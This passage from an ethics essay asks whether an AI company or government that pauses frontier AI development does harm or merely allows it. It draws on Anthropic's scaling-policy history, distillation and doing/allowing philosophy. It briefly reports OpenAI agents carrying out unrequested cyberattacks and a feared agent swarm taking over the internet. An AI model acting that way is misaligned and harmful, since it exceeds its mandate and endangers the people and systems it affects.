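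Evidence of a pause can be ambiguous, as shown by Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Archimedes wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Jacob Young answered that a fake pause, after such a public statement, would probably provoke a whistleblower. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, wrote that OpenAI had slowed down by about the same amount that autumn because of safety problems. If so, it would be hard to say whether OpenAI had joined a pause or merely been slowed by its own problems. An earlier commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* similarly argued that a company's announcement that it has halted is not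 credible without some assurance.

Irving's design faces this difficulty too, but later, when the company has to decide whether to resume. The company could reduce the problem by saying in advance what would count as a rival joining the pause. For instance, it might restart after three months unless at least one rival had let outside inspectors confirm that its large training runs had stopped.

In his later reply, Alexander compared stopping alone to Ukraine surrendering, or to a country scrapping its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace answered with the analogy of a safety company that starts building a doomsday device on the grounds that its staff are more upstanding than a competitor's. The analogies differ on whether the party that stops was protecting anyone. Ukraine's army physically stops invaders, and nuclear weapons may deter an attack, so giving them up removes a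 barrier. A second doomsday device stops nobody from building the first. Irving's proposal is more like a ceasefire that one side begins and will end if the other side keeps shooting, so neither writer's comparison fits it very well.

### What a lead could hold back

A leading company might protect people by setting standards that others copy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes this as getting AI companies to compete on safety. He later added that it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, so it is a different kind of protection from Plan C. As Mowshowitz points out, a company can set an example from second place. If that is right, a careful company could fall a few months behind and still keep most of this influence.

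A lead could also give the company time for safety research, though how much depends on how far behind its rivals are. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up almost half the lead. Anthropic's delay is a small example of a company using its lead for safety work.

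A few months may not be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, a short lead may be better than nothing but will protect people only from faults that researchers can find and repair quickly. If the last few months of research would be enough, Alexander has a good reason to save that time.

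Finally, a leading company might influence the law. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development within nine hours. Politicians may listen to companies with first-hand knowledge of the most advanced systems. But they might find a company more convincing if it had already stopped at its own expense, and a conditional pause is partly an attempt to earn that credibility.

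### What rivals learn from the leader

The same lead can also make the danger worse. A leader spurs its rivals to compete and shows them which methods work, so they waste less money on methods that don't. It may even provide their training material through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on answers from a powerful "teacher" model.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University wrote in November 2024 that they had chosen about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation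 is attractive because a team pays for one difficult answer and can then reuse it many times.

A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The documents do not settle the question, because they show that developers use distillation but not how far behind they would be without it. In the Shanghai example, the researchers were improving a large model that Alibaba had already built. Reuters also notes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

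The borrowing goes both ways. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models, which anyone can download and adapt. If a leader stopped, its rivals would still have other models to learn from.

The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by more advanced companies. This favours a pause, because followers who depend on the leader's next model will have less to copy if it never arrives. But the effect would be weaker if other leading companies carried on, or if the paused company kept selling access to its existing models, as Irving's plan to move staff to product work suggests it would. To slow its followers substantially, the company would also have to make its models harder to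 distil.

A careful leader's safety tests may protect people while its models help a rival catch up. The evidence therefore doesn't support treating the leader as simply a barrier to harm or simply an added danger. If helping the rival does more harm than the tests prevent, a pause removes some protection but leaves people safer overall.

### An invented example

The following risks are made up. Suppose there is a 10% risk of catastrophe if the careful leader keeps building. If it pauses, there is a 40% chance that its rivals join, in which case the risk falls to 5%. If they do not join, the leader resumes with a smaller lead, and the risk is 12%. The total risk of pausing is then

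0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 12% = 9.2%.

This is slightly lower than the risk of continuing. Now suppose that the leader never resumes when others fail to join, and that less careful rivals take over, with a risk of 20%. The total is then

0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%.

The conditional pause comes out ahead by less than one percentage point, so small changes to the inputs could reverse the result. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

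| Input | Value in the example | The conditional pause is safer if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that rivals join | 40% | above about 29% |
| Risk if they join | 5% | below 7% |
| Risk if they do not and the leader resumes | 12% | below about 13.3% |
| Risk if the leader never pauses | 10% | above 9.2% |

A pause that never ends reduces overall risk only if the chance that rivals join is above 67%, compared with 29% for a pause that ends if they do not follow. The threshold is higher because a failed pause adds ten percentage points of risk when the leader cannot end it, rather than two.

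RogerDearnaley, the commenter who mentioned OpenAI, used similar reasoning to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. He wrote that if there is an 80% chance that things go well when Anthropic moves quickly, and a 60% chance when another company does, stopping alone is a bad bet. Those figures imply risks of 20% and 40%, double the example's risks for continuing and for letting rivals take over. If the risk after a successful pause is doubled too, a permanent pause still needs a 67% chance that others will join. But his argument leaves out both the chance that others join and the possibility that the company starts again, so it works well against the policy Alexander attacked but much less well against Irving's.

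The chance that rivals will join a pause is also easy to overstate, because only the increase caused by the pause counts. If the four companies that endorsed a slower pace in September were going to slow down anyway, the 10% risk of continuing should already reflect that, and one company's pause achieves less than it seems to.

Much also depends on whether the company can resume. With the other numbers unchanged, continuing is safer unless the company is at least 83% likely to resume after a failed pause. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that AI development, once stopped, would stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. The LessWrong user wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, replies in effect that investment depends on momentum,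 which will be difficult to regain once lost. Both discuss a halt to AI development in general. A single company might find it easier to resume, because its rivals would have kept the market alive, or harder, because its investors and best engineers could have moved to those rivals.

A leader that pauses might also rush once it resumes. Another comment under *AI pause will likely backfire* suggests that progress may partly catch up with its earlier trend after a pause ends. Powerful AI would then arrive later, but people would have less time to deal with the most dangerous stage. A single company that caught up this way would regain some of its lost lead but might have less time for testing.

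### Lifting the net and putting it back

No published author seems to have classified a conditional pause as doing or allowing harm, so the verdicts here are inferences from the net cases. Suppose the firefighter takes his own net away for ten minutes and then puts it back. If nobody jumps while it is gone, there is no harm to classify. If someone jumps and dies, the firefighter allows the death on both Woollard's test and McMahan's, just as he would if he had taken the net away for good.

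A conditional pause is not quite like removing a net and putting the same one back, because the company may have lost six weeks of its lead. Suppose that two years later a patient dies from a fault in a rival's system that the company would have found with those six weeks. The company has allowed her death, as it would have by stopping permanently. A short pause probably leads to fewer such deaths than a permanent stop, but the company still allows each one.

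Moving staff to safety work keeps part of the protection in place. In the hospital example, because the developer had stopped, nobody invented the test. Under Irving's design, the people who would have invented it might still do so, perhaps sooner with extra colleagues. This would be harder if the fault appeared only in systems more capable than any they had to study. In that case, the company would keep its protection against known dangers but give up some protection against new ones.

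The verdict changes when the company resumes. If its new system then kills someone, the company has done harm, just as if it had never paused. This is true even though it warned its rivals that it would resume if they carried on.

If the lead was never going to save anyone, the company allowed no deaths by giving it up. Usually nobody could establish whether the lead would have saved anyone at the time, and perhaps not even afterwards. The company has to decide based on risk, but whether it allowed a particular death depends partly on what its work would actually have prevented.

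### Why the lower risk may not decide the matter

The totals in the example combine catastrophes the leader would cause with those other companies would cause. To separate them, suppose the leader's own systems account for 4 of the 10 percentage points if it keeps building, and 4 of the 12 if it resumes after a failed pause. Suppose also that they account for 2 of the 5 if the others join the pause and everyone later builds more carefully, and none of the 20 if the leader never resumes.

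| What the leader does | Risk from its own systems | Risk from other companies' systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps building | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| Pauses, and resumes if nobody joins | 3.2% | 6% | 9.2% |
| Pauses, and never resumes if nobody joins | 0.8% | 13.2% | 14% |

With these numbers, a defender of the doctrine and someone who only wants to reduce the total risk can both prefer the conditional pause to continuing. But suppose the leader resumes in a hurry, so that its own systems account for 6 of the 12 percentage points of risk after a failed pause. The total risk of catastrophe is still 9.2%, which is lower than if the leader had never paused, but the risk from its own systems is now 4.4%, which is higher.

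The last row shows the opposite conflict. Compared with continuing, a pause that never ends raises the total risk by 4 points but lowers the risk from the company's own systems by 3.2 points. If the company keeps building because the total is lower, it is choosing to put people in more danger from itself to reduce the danger from others. Under the doctrine, that choice needs a stronger justification than the lower total alone.

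Unlike Foot's jeep driver, the company can reply that the people it endangers are also the people it hopes to protect, since a worldwide catastrophe would threaten nearly everyone. The person on the narrow road gains nothing when the driver runs him over to reach the five, but each person the company endangers might be safer on balance, which makes the added danger easier to justify. Even so, a surgeon whose operation would make a patient safer on balance still needs consent if the patient can give it, and an AI company cannot ask everyone its systems might kill.

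## Pledges, missions and law: has the public been given a claim to protection?

On Woollard's account, the firefighter merely allows the jumper to die if he takes back his own net. But if he had promised the jumper that the net would stay, the jumper would have a claim to it based on more than need, and the firefighter would do harm by taking it away. A careful developer that stops work might be in the same position if it had promised people its protection, or if a contract or law entitled them to it.

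No published author seems to have examined AI companies' pledges in this way, so the verdicts below are inferences from Woollard's conditions. The main pledge to examine is Anthropic's 2023 pledge to stop work in certain circumstances, which it withdrew in 2026. If that pledge gave the public a claim, it was a claim to a pause.

### The pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic divided AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. It put its own models at level two. A model would belong at level three if access to it would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Before training a level-three model, the company had to be able to protect it from theft. Before releasing one, the company had to have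 experts try, and fail, to get dangerous help from the model.

Anthropic planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and also every three months. If a test suggested that the model was close to the next level and the precautions for that level were not ready, the company would stop training until they were. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

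Anthropic's one large exception was that it might loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and in a footnote the company rejected the idea that its models could acceptably pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did.

In October 2024 Anthropic loosened its policy. As GovAI explains, the second version allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent precautions. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the original policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

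### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic dropped the general pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and kept only the commitments to delay that depend on its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic gave reasons besides its rivals. It had found the thresholds much harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not clearly shown that the risk was high. Governments had also acted slowly. And some of the precautions for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to take alone.

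The last reason is a weak argument for withdrawing the pledge. Anthropic had promised to take the precautions or pause, so if it could not take them, it should have paused. The argument about rivals is better, but the company knew in 2023 that it had rivals.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME that the change was understandable but showed that methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's capabilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger might grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

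GovAI researchers disliked the change at first but later mostly accepted it. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they already doubted that the company would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a commitment it would not follow. Honesty is a good reason to warn people that you won't keep a promise, but the warning does not cancel the promise unless the promise allowed for that or its recipients agree.

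### Was it a promise to the public?

Philosophers disagree about what makes a promise binding. T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), roughly, that if I deliberately lead you to expect that I will do something, knowing that you want to be sure of it, I must do it unless you release me. Anthropic called its policy a public commitment and presumably wanted people to believe it, but it is harder to say whom it had promised.

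Anthropic may have made a promise to the British government. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming that government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of its own policy. A government can accept a promise on its citizens' behalf, which might give them a claim to what was promised. But Anthropic also said that it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy, which sounds more like announcing a decision than making a promise. Going back on an announced decision does not, by itself, wrong the people who heard it.

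The public never formally accepted Anthropic's pledge, though that may not matter much. Someone who offers a reward for a lost dog owes it to whoever returns the dog, even if the two have never spoken. But the finder acted because of the offer, and a member of the public would have a stronger claim if she had similarly relied on the pledge.

Some people did rely on the company's reputation. Amodei writes that recruits joined because of its responsible practices. An engineer who turned down a better-paid job because of the pledge would have a real complaint when the company withdrew it. But her complaint would be about her career, and a hospital patient who had never heard of the policy would gain no claim from it.

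The patient would have a better case if others had relied on the pledge on her behalf, for instance if legislators had dropped a bill requiring pauses because the companies had already promised them. From what is known, the pledge seems instead to have encouraged other safeguards. Anthropic believes that the principles behind its policy helped inform early AI laws, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks.

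Anthropic's right to revise the policy weakens the pledge most, and the company said from the start that the policy would change. Someone who promises to do something unless he changes his mind has promised almost nothing. Anthropic had promised a little more than that, because it needed its board's approval for any change and had to publish the change before acting on it. People could therefore reasonably expect the company to follow the current policy and not to abandon it in secret. The company seems to have accepted this, since in 2024 it admitted, among other lapses, that it had finished a round of tests three days late.

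The right to revise must also have limits, or a company could wait until a pause was required and then abolish the requirement. According to Semafor, a member of Anthropic's board defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast to remove that flexibility, because he knew he would want to change course when he heard the Sirens.

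Anthropic said it was rewriting the policy before its models reached the higher levels, but they were close to one threshold, the ability to automate the work of a junior AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do this, while admitting that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. Two weeks after that judgement, Anthropic removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

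At most, then, the public had a claim that Anthropic would follow its policy until it openly changed it, and would not change it merely to escape a duty that had already taken effect. The narrow margin can fairly be criticized, but it does not show that the company broke this limited promise. GovAI adds that many people thought the pledge was more binding than it was, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. If so, the company may owe something to the people it misled, even if it never owed them a pause.

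### When a pledge changes the verdict

Suppose, though, that the pledge did bind Anthropic, and that the company kept training a model when it should have paused. If a fault in the model then killed a patient, the company would have done harm, with or without the pledge. Breaking the promise would be a further wrong, but withdrawing it beforehand would not change the harm into one the company merely allowed.

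A claim to protection affects whether an agent does or allows harm only when the harm depends on something being missing. In version 3.0, Anthropic still commits to keeping filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. Suppose a company with such a commitment switches its filters off to save money, and a customer uses its model to make a poison that kills people. The filters were the company's own barrier. If its commitment gave the victims a claim to them, then on Woollard's test both the company and the poisoner have done harm. Her amendment about guns might give the same result without any commitment if it also covers brake cables, since a filter is a safety device on the company's own machine.

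A binding pledge to pause might even make Anthropic answerable for a rival's system. According to GovAI, a pause would have been a credible warning and could have led others to act. Suppose it would have led to a law stopping the rival. If Anthropic carries on and the rival's system kills a patient, she has died because Anthropic did not pause, and she had a claim to that pause. Woollard's conditions then seem to imply that Anthropic did harm to her.

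That is hard to believe. If a lifeguard breaks his contract by staying in bed and a swimmer drowns, most people would say that he let her drown. Perhaps a claim to protection turns allowing harm into doing harm only when the barrier is already in place, like a net or a filter, and not when it consists of promised future work or restraint. Woollard's conditions, as Blair reports them, do not make this distinction.

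### Promises to carry on

To show that a pause does harm rather than allows it, a critic needs a pledge to continue development. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to address AI's impact on society effectively. The company was explaining why it wanted to lead, without promising anyone that it would stay in the lead.

The same charter also committed OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared OpenAI's values, cared about safety and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The company left the details to later agreements, so even the other project would have had trouble showing that these conditions had been met.

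Anthropic's mission is no more definite. Amodei hoped the company would leave the world at less risk than if it did not exist. He also writes that if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". Someone who held Anthropic to its mission could therefore demand that it continue or that it stop, depending on which they thought was safer.

Anthropic treats slowing down as compatible with its mission. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei said the delay in pretraining would last until at least January and that no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve later ones.

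Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI's business has had the same form since October 2025. Delaware law governs both companies, and under it directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders with a large enough stake, generally 2%, can sue over how the directors weigh these interests. Even they could hardly insist on a more powerful model if the directors reasonably thought a pause was better for the public.

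An ordinary contract can create a much clearer claim. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to keep its existing models available to its partners during a pause. If a hospital had paid for access and the company cut it off without warning, the company might well do harm to a patient who died as a result.

| Pledge | What people could claim if it were binding | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause | That the company stop when its precautions fall behind | The company reserved the right to change it |
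| OpenAI's 2018 pledge about a rival project | That the company stop competing and help | Nobody outside could easily tell when it applied |
| A mission to lead on safety | That the company carry on while this makes people safer | It promises nobody anything specific |
| A contract to supply a safety service | That the company keep the service running | It does not require new models |

### What the law adds

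In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) adds that the signatories left open the possibility of later legislation. The accord has a clearer recipient than a policy that one company adopts by itself, so it looks more like a promise. But controls and audits mainly protect people from the signatories' systems, so the accord hardly gives anyone a claim to protection from a rival's systems.

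California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some promises enforceable. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. They may change the framework but must publish any important change, with their reasons, within 30 days. If a developer breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but members of the public cannot sue. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is much the same, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

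The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks to society. Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, under which they commit to writing a safety framework and following it. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaches the Act, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

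A company can keep these legal duties separate from its broader pledges. Anthropic, for example, addresses the laws through public documents that include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. California may therefore be unable to enforce a promise in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

The public may have a claim even though only the state can sue. Only a prosecutor can charge someone with assault, but the victim still had a right not to be hit. These laws exist to protect people from catastrophes, so those people plausibly have a moral claim to developers' compliance. If a developer switched off a filter that its framework required, and a customer then used the model to poison someone, the victim's claim to the filter would rest on law as well as need. But her claim would cover only what the developer had written into its framework, which it could rewrite.

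None of the three laws obliges a developer to keep building, or to protect people from its rivals. A legislature could create such a duty, for example by paying a careful developer to scan other companies' systems on behalf of hospitals and forbidding it to stop scanning without six months' notice. The developer could still cancel its next training run, but on Woollard's test it would do harm if it switched the scanner off overnight and a patient died.

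## A slowdown that binds developers in one country only

When a company stops work, any protection it withdraws is protection it was providing itself, but a government that orders companies to slow down withdraws protection that somebody else was providing. The government is therefore more like a stranger who moves the firefighter's net.

Such an order is becoming easier to imagine in the United States. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation has largely stalled but could move once Democrats take over Congress in January. Popli (2026) reports in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* that one Democrat, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, has called for an immediate pause on developing advanced models and building data centres. The usual objection, which Leavy (2026) makes in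 the title of *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, is that developers abroad would carry on.

### How much of a lead there is to spend

The law that Amodei outlined on 30 November 2026 would slow American companies without halting them. They would have to assess the risks of each frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, and give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). The government could also stop a company from training a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls this close to a licence to train and thinks it is the most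 far-reaching idea in Amodei's essay.

Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he does not think competition with China rules out a slowdown. As Mowshowitz summarises the argument, the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and it has other ways to hold China back. Amodei supports three bills meant to do this.

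Lifland, replying the next day for the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This plan is much like Irving's conditional pause, except that a country would pause instead of a company.

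Amodei also wants an understanding with China on safety, while keeping American controls on chip exports. Lifland takes him to imply that the risk can become very small without such an understanding, though he admits that Amodei never says so. Lifland disagrees because he thinks safety research will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei, by contrast, wrote in September that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk.

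The two may not disagree much about the size of the lead. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's best models several months or more behind. With that lead, the US might stay ahead through Amodei's waiting period, which Lifland's group estimates would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would lose the lead in a slowdown lasting many years.

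A slowdown might also shorten the lead by less than its length suggests. *America First*, a Substack post, argues that slowing American developers would probably slow foreign open models too. It relies on one researcher's rough estimate of what drives those models' progress, which is thin evidence, though it fits what Reuters found about distillation. Even so, we can assume for the sake of argument that a slowdown would leave some people less protected from foreign systems.

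### Somebody else's scanner

Neither McMahan nor Woollard discusses a government that halts an industry, so the verdicts here come from applying their tests to a new case. In that case, an American company runs a free service that checks other developers' systems for faults, and a hospital relies on it to check a foreign system. Congress halts the company's AI work, the service closes, and a patient dies from a fault that the service would have caught.

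If the company had closed the service by choice, it would have merely allowed her death on both tests. But McMahan counts removing a barrier as allowing harm only if the person who removes the barrier also provided it. Congress did not provide the scanner, so on his test Congress has done harm. This is true even if Congress meant the halt to be short, just as a stranger who borrows the firefighter's net for ten minutes does harm to anyone who lands on the pavement in that time.

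The case also lacks the two marks of letting die that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Kamm. The patient lost help from the company rather than from Congress, and Congress could have spared her by leaving the company alone. Quinn's account probably leads to the same conclusion. Unlike a company that cancels its own training run, Congress had no safety work to neglect, so its most direct contribution to the harm seems to be the order.

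The other accounts are milder. Rickless would say that Congress allowed the death, while Barry and Øverland would say that Congress enabled it. Hanser would say that Congress prevented the patient from being saved, and that this was worse than allowing her death because the scanner did not belong to the government.

Congress might reply that it and the company are a team, like two firefighters from the same station. This reply has some merit. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* credits the democracies' lead in computing power partly to American export controls. If that lead protects people, the government helped provide the protection, and because the lead needs further effort to last, McMahan could treat reducing it as allowing harm. The scanner is different because the company built and ran it alone.

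Members of a team also usually share an aim and accept the team's decisions. Amodei has asked for a government that can block training, so a government that blocked Anthropic's training would arguably be withdrawing the company's protection with its agreement. A company that had fought the law would not have agreed, so on McMahan's test the same law might allow harm when it stops Anthropic and do harm when it stops that company. This sounds odd, but in the original case it also matters whether the firefighter told the stranger to take the net.

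### What the companies have put at the public's disposal

On Woollard's conditions, as Blair reports them, removing a barrier counts as doing harm if the barrier's owner has legitimately authorised its use to protect the victim. The company owned the scanner and was running it for the hospital's patients, so Congress has done harm on this test too.

Authorising a protection takes much less than promising it. The jumper need not have heard of the net, and the net's owner can take it back. So a company's stated purposes may matter even if they are too vague to give anyone a claim against it. Amodei writes that he helped found Anthropic to reduce the risk from AI "for everyone in the industry". This aim would not oblige Anthropic to keep publishing safety tests, but it is good evidence that the tests are meant to protect the public, and that a government that suppressed them would be removing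 an authorised protection.

A lead is harder to treat this way, even if a company can own one. Suppose Bob parks his car on the slope to go shopping, and it happens to stand between Victor and the boulder. A thief drives it off, and the boulder kills Victor. The car was not Victor's, and Bob never offered it as a shield. On Woollard's conditions, the thief has wronged Bob but merely allowed Victor's death, whereas McMahan would say that the thief killed Victor. A company that stays ahead to make money may also protect people only by accident. If so, a government that ends its lead is in the same position toward the public as the thief is toward Victor, though unlike the thief it may be fully entitled to act.

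Most proposed slowdowns would mainly stop companies from developing new things. Woollard discusses preventing the creation of a barrier together with removing one, and holds that some cases of each count as doing harm and others as allowing it. Imagine a policeman who holds the firefighter back while the firefighter still has the net folded under his arm. The policeman plausibly does harm, because the net exists, its owner is trying to use it, and a particular man is falling. Now imagine an official who closes a factory that would have made nets. Some of the people who fall from buildings over the next ten years will die because they lack a net, but hardly anyone would say that the official killed them. A ban on training future models is more like closing the factory.

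The table compares a company that stops by choice with a government that makes it stop. McMahan's verdicts on the government assume that the government and the company are not a team.

| What ends | The company ends it by choice | The government orders it to end |
|---|---|---|
| A scanning service that the hospital already relies on | Allowing on both tests | Doing on both tests |
| A lead that protects people only by accident | Allowing on both tests | Allowing for Woollard, doing for McMahan |
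| Research that would have produced a new scanner | Allowing on both tests | Probably allowing for Woollard, unclear for McMahan |

None of these verdicts depends on the patient's nationality. If the company also runs its scanner for hospitals in Kenya, it has authorised the scanner to protect Kenyan patients, and an American law that shuts the scanner down does harm to them too.

Woollard's remarks on trade agreements suggest a possible reply. She considers whether rich countries contribute to global poverty when they negotiate agreements that are bad for poor ones. Their conduct looks more like doing harm if the victims have a claim, not based on need, to the barriers that would have protected them, and more like allowing harm if the rich countries have such a claim. An American government might say that the country's AI capacity belongs to the nation. But companies own the computers and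 models, so the government would need to explain why it has a claim to them that holds even against the companies' wishes.

### What voters can authorise

One explanation might be that citizens have authorised their government to control the industry. Stanton reports that voters in the November midterms signalled that they were "unhappy about AI". Their unhappiness gives Congress a reason to act, but it is far from an agreement to lose a particular protection.

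Even if people explicitly agreed to a slowdown, their agreement would affect whether it was justified more than whether it counted as doing harm or allowing it. A doctor who gives a lethal injection at the patient's request has still killed him, though the request may greatly affect whether the doctor acted wrongly. A majority also cannot agree on behalf of everyone else, including Kenyan patients, who had no vote. Quinn defended the doctrine partly on the ground that a person's body should not be at the community's disposal, and a community vote does not address that concern.

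A better argument rests on the limits of what the companies own. A society can attach conditions to owning powerful machines, and nobody can grant a right he doesn't have. If I rent a wall, I can let my neighbours shelter behind it, but I cannot give them a right to it against my landlord. Likewise, if the law had always let the government halt dangerous training, companies could protect the public only subject to that power. A government that used the power would then resemble an owner taking back his net. This reasoning would also cover foreign patients, because their protection came through the company and could be no more secure than the company's own rights.

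The power to remove a protection would have to exist before anyone depended on that protection. Otherwise a government could outlaw a safety net just before pulling it away and claim to have merely let the jumper die. So "legitimately", in Woollard's condition, must mean more than "legally at that moment". Amodei wants decisions to block training to follow a well-defined administrative process. A company working under such a process would know from the start that its protection might end. An order that came without warning would be harder to defend as merely allowing harm.

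### A net that may injure the people beneath it

So far the companies have appeared only as protectors, but their own systems may also kill people. In his September essay, Amodei discusses the OpenAI agents that carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, and says that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. A government could therefore say that stopping such companies interrupts a harmful sequence of events.

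Suppose the firefighter's net hangs from a worn steel cable that may snap and kill people on the pavement. A safety inspector takes the net down, and the jumper dies. The inspector has prevented harm to the people on the pavement, but has still removed the jumper's protection, because the jumper is not one of the people the inspector protected.

It matters which description applies to the jumper. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American systems would kill ten people if work continued, and that foreign systems would kill six others if the government halted it. If the government allows the six deaths, saving the ten is probably reason enough to halt the work. If it does harm to the six, under the doctrine it needs a stronger reason than a net gain of four lives.

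The government's case is stronger when the protector has no right to impose the danger. Suppose an ambulance is driving a patient to hospital along a crowded pavement. The police stop it, and the patient dies. It is hard to believe that the police killed her. Woollard's condition offers an explanation. The ambulance service could not legitimately authorise a rescue that ran people over, so the patient's protection never included the use of the pavement, and the police merely allowed her to die. McMahan's test has no such condition. Applied strictly, it implies that the police did harm, because they did not provide the ambulance. This counts against the test, at least unless it is amended for dangerous rescues.

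By the same reasoning, a government that stops a reckless developer merely allows whatever harm the developer would have prevented. But every ambulance puts some pedestrians at risk, and police who stopped them all would still be taking something from the patients. Whether the government does harm or allows it therefore depends on how much danger a protector may impose on others, which is much of what people are already arguing about. Amodei believes that the right choices can make AI's risks very small. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He repeats in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that slowing down is not enough and the car has to stop. If he is right, the companies are like an ambulance driving on the pavement. If Amodei is right,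 a careful company is closer to an ordinary ambulance, and a government that halts it may be responsible for the harm it would have prevented.

A protection may also endanger the people it protects. If the worn cable was more likely to kill the jumper than the net was to save him, the inspector had a good reason to take the net down for the jumper's sake. The inspector may still have removed the one thing that would have saved the jumper, just as a treatment that improves a patient's chances may be what kills her.

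### Stopping only the dangerous part

If the police could easily have told the ambulance driver to get back on the road but impounded the ambulance instead, the danger to pedestrians would not excuse them. Similarly, a government cannot justify closing the scanner by pointing to the risks of training new models if it could have stopped the training and left the scanner running.

Exemptions for safety work can therefore change whether a slowdown does harm or allows it. Anthropic's 14-day rule, which Häggström quotes, bars a new model only from research aimed at making future models more capable, so the company can use the model for safety research from the first day. A law with a similar exemption would leave existing services in place, and the public would lose mainly the protection that more advanced models might have brought. Such a law would be more like closing the net factory. The exemption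 would have to cover the computers and staff that the services need, since permission to run a scanner is of little use to a company that can no longer afford one.

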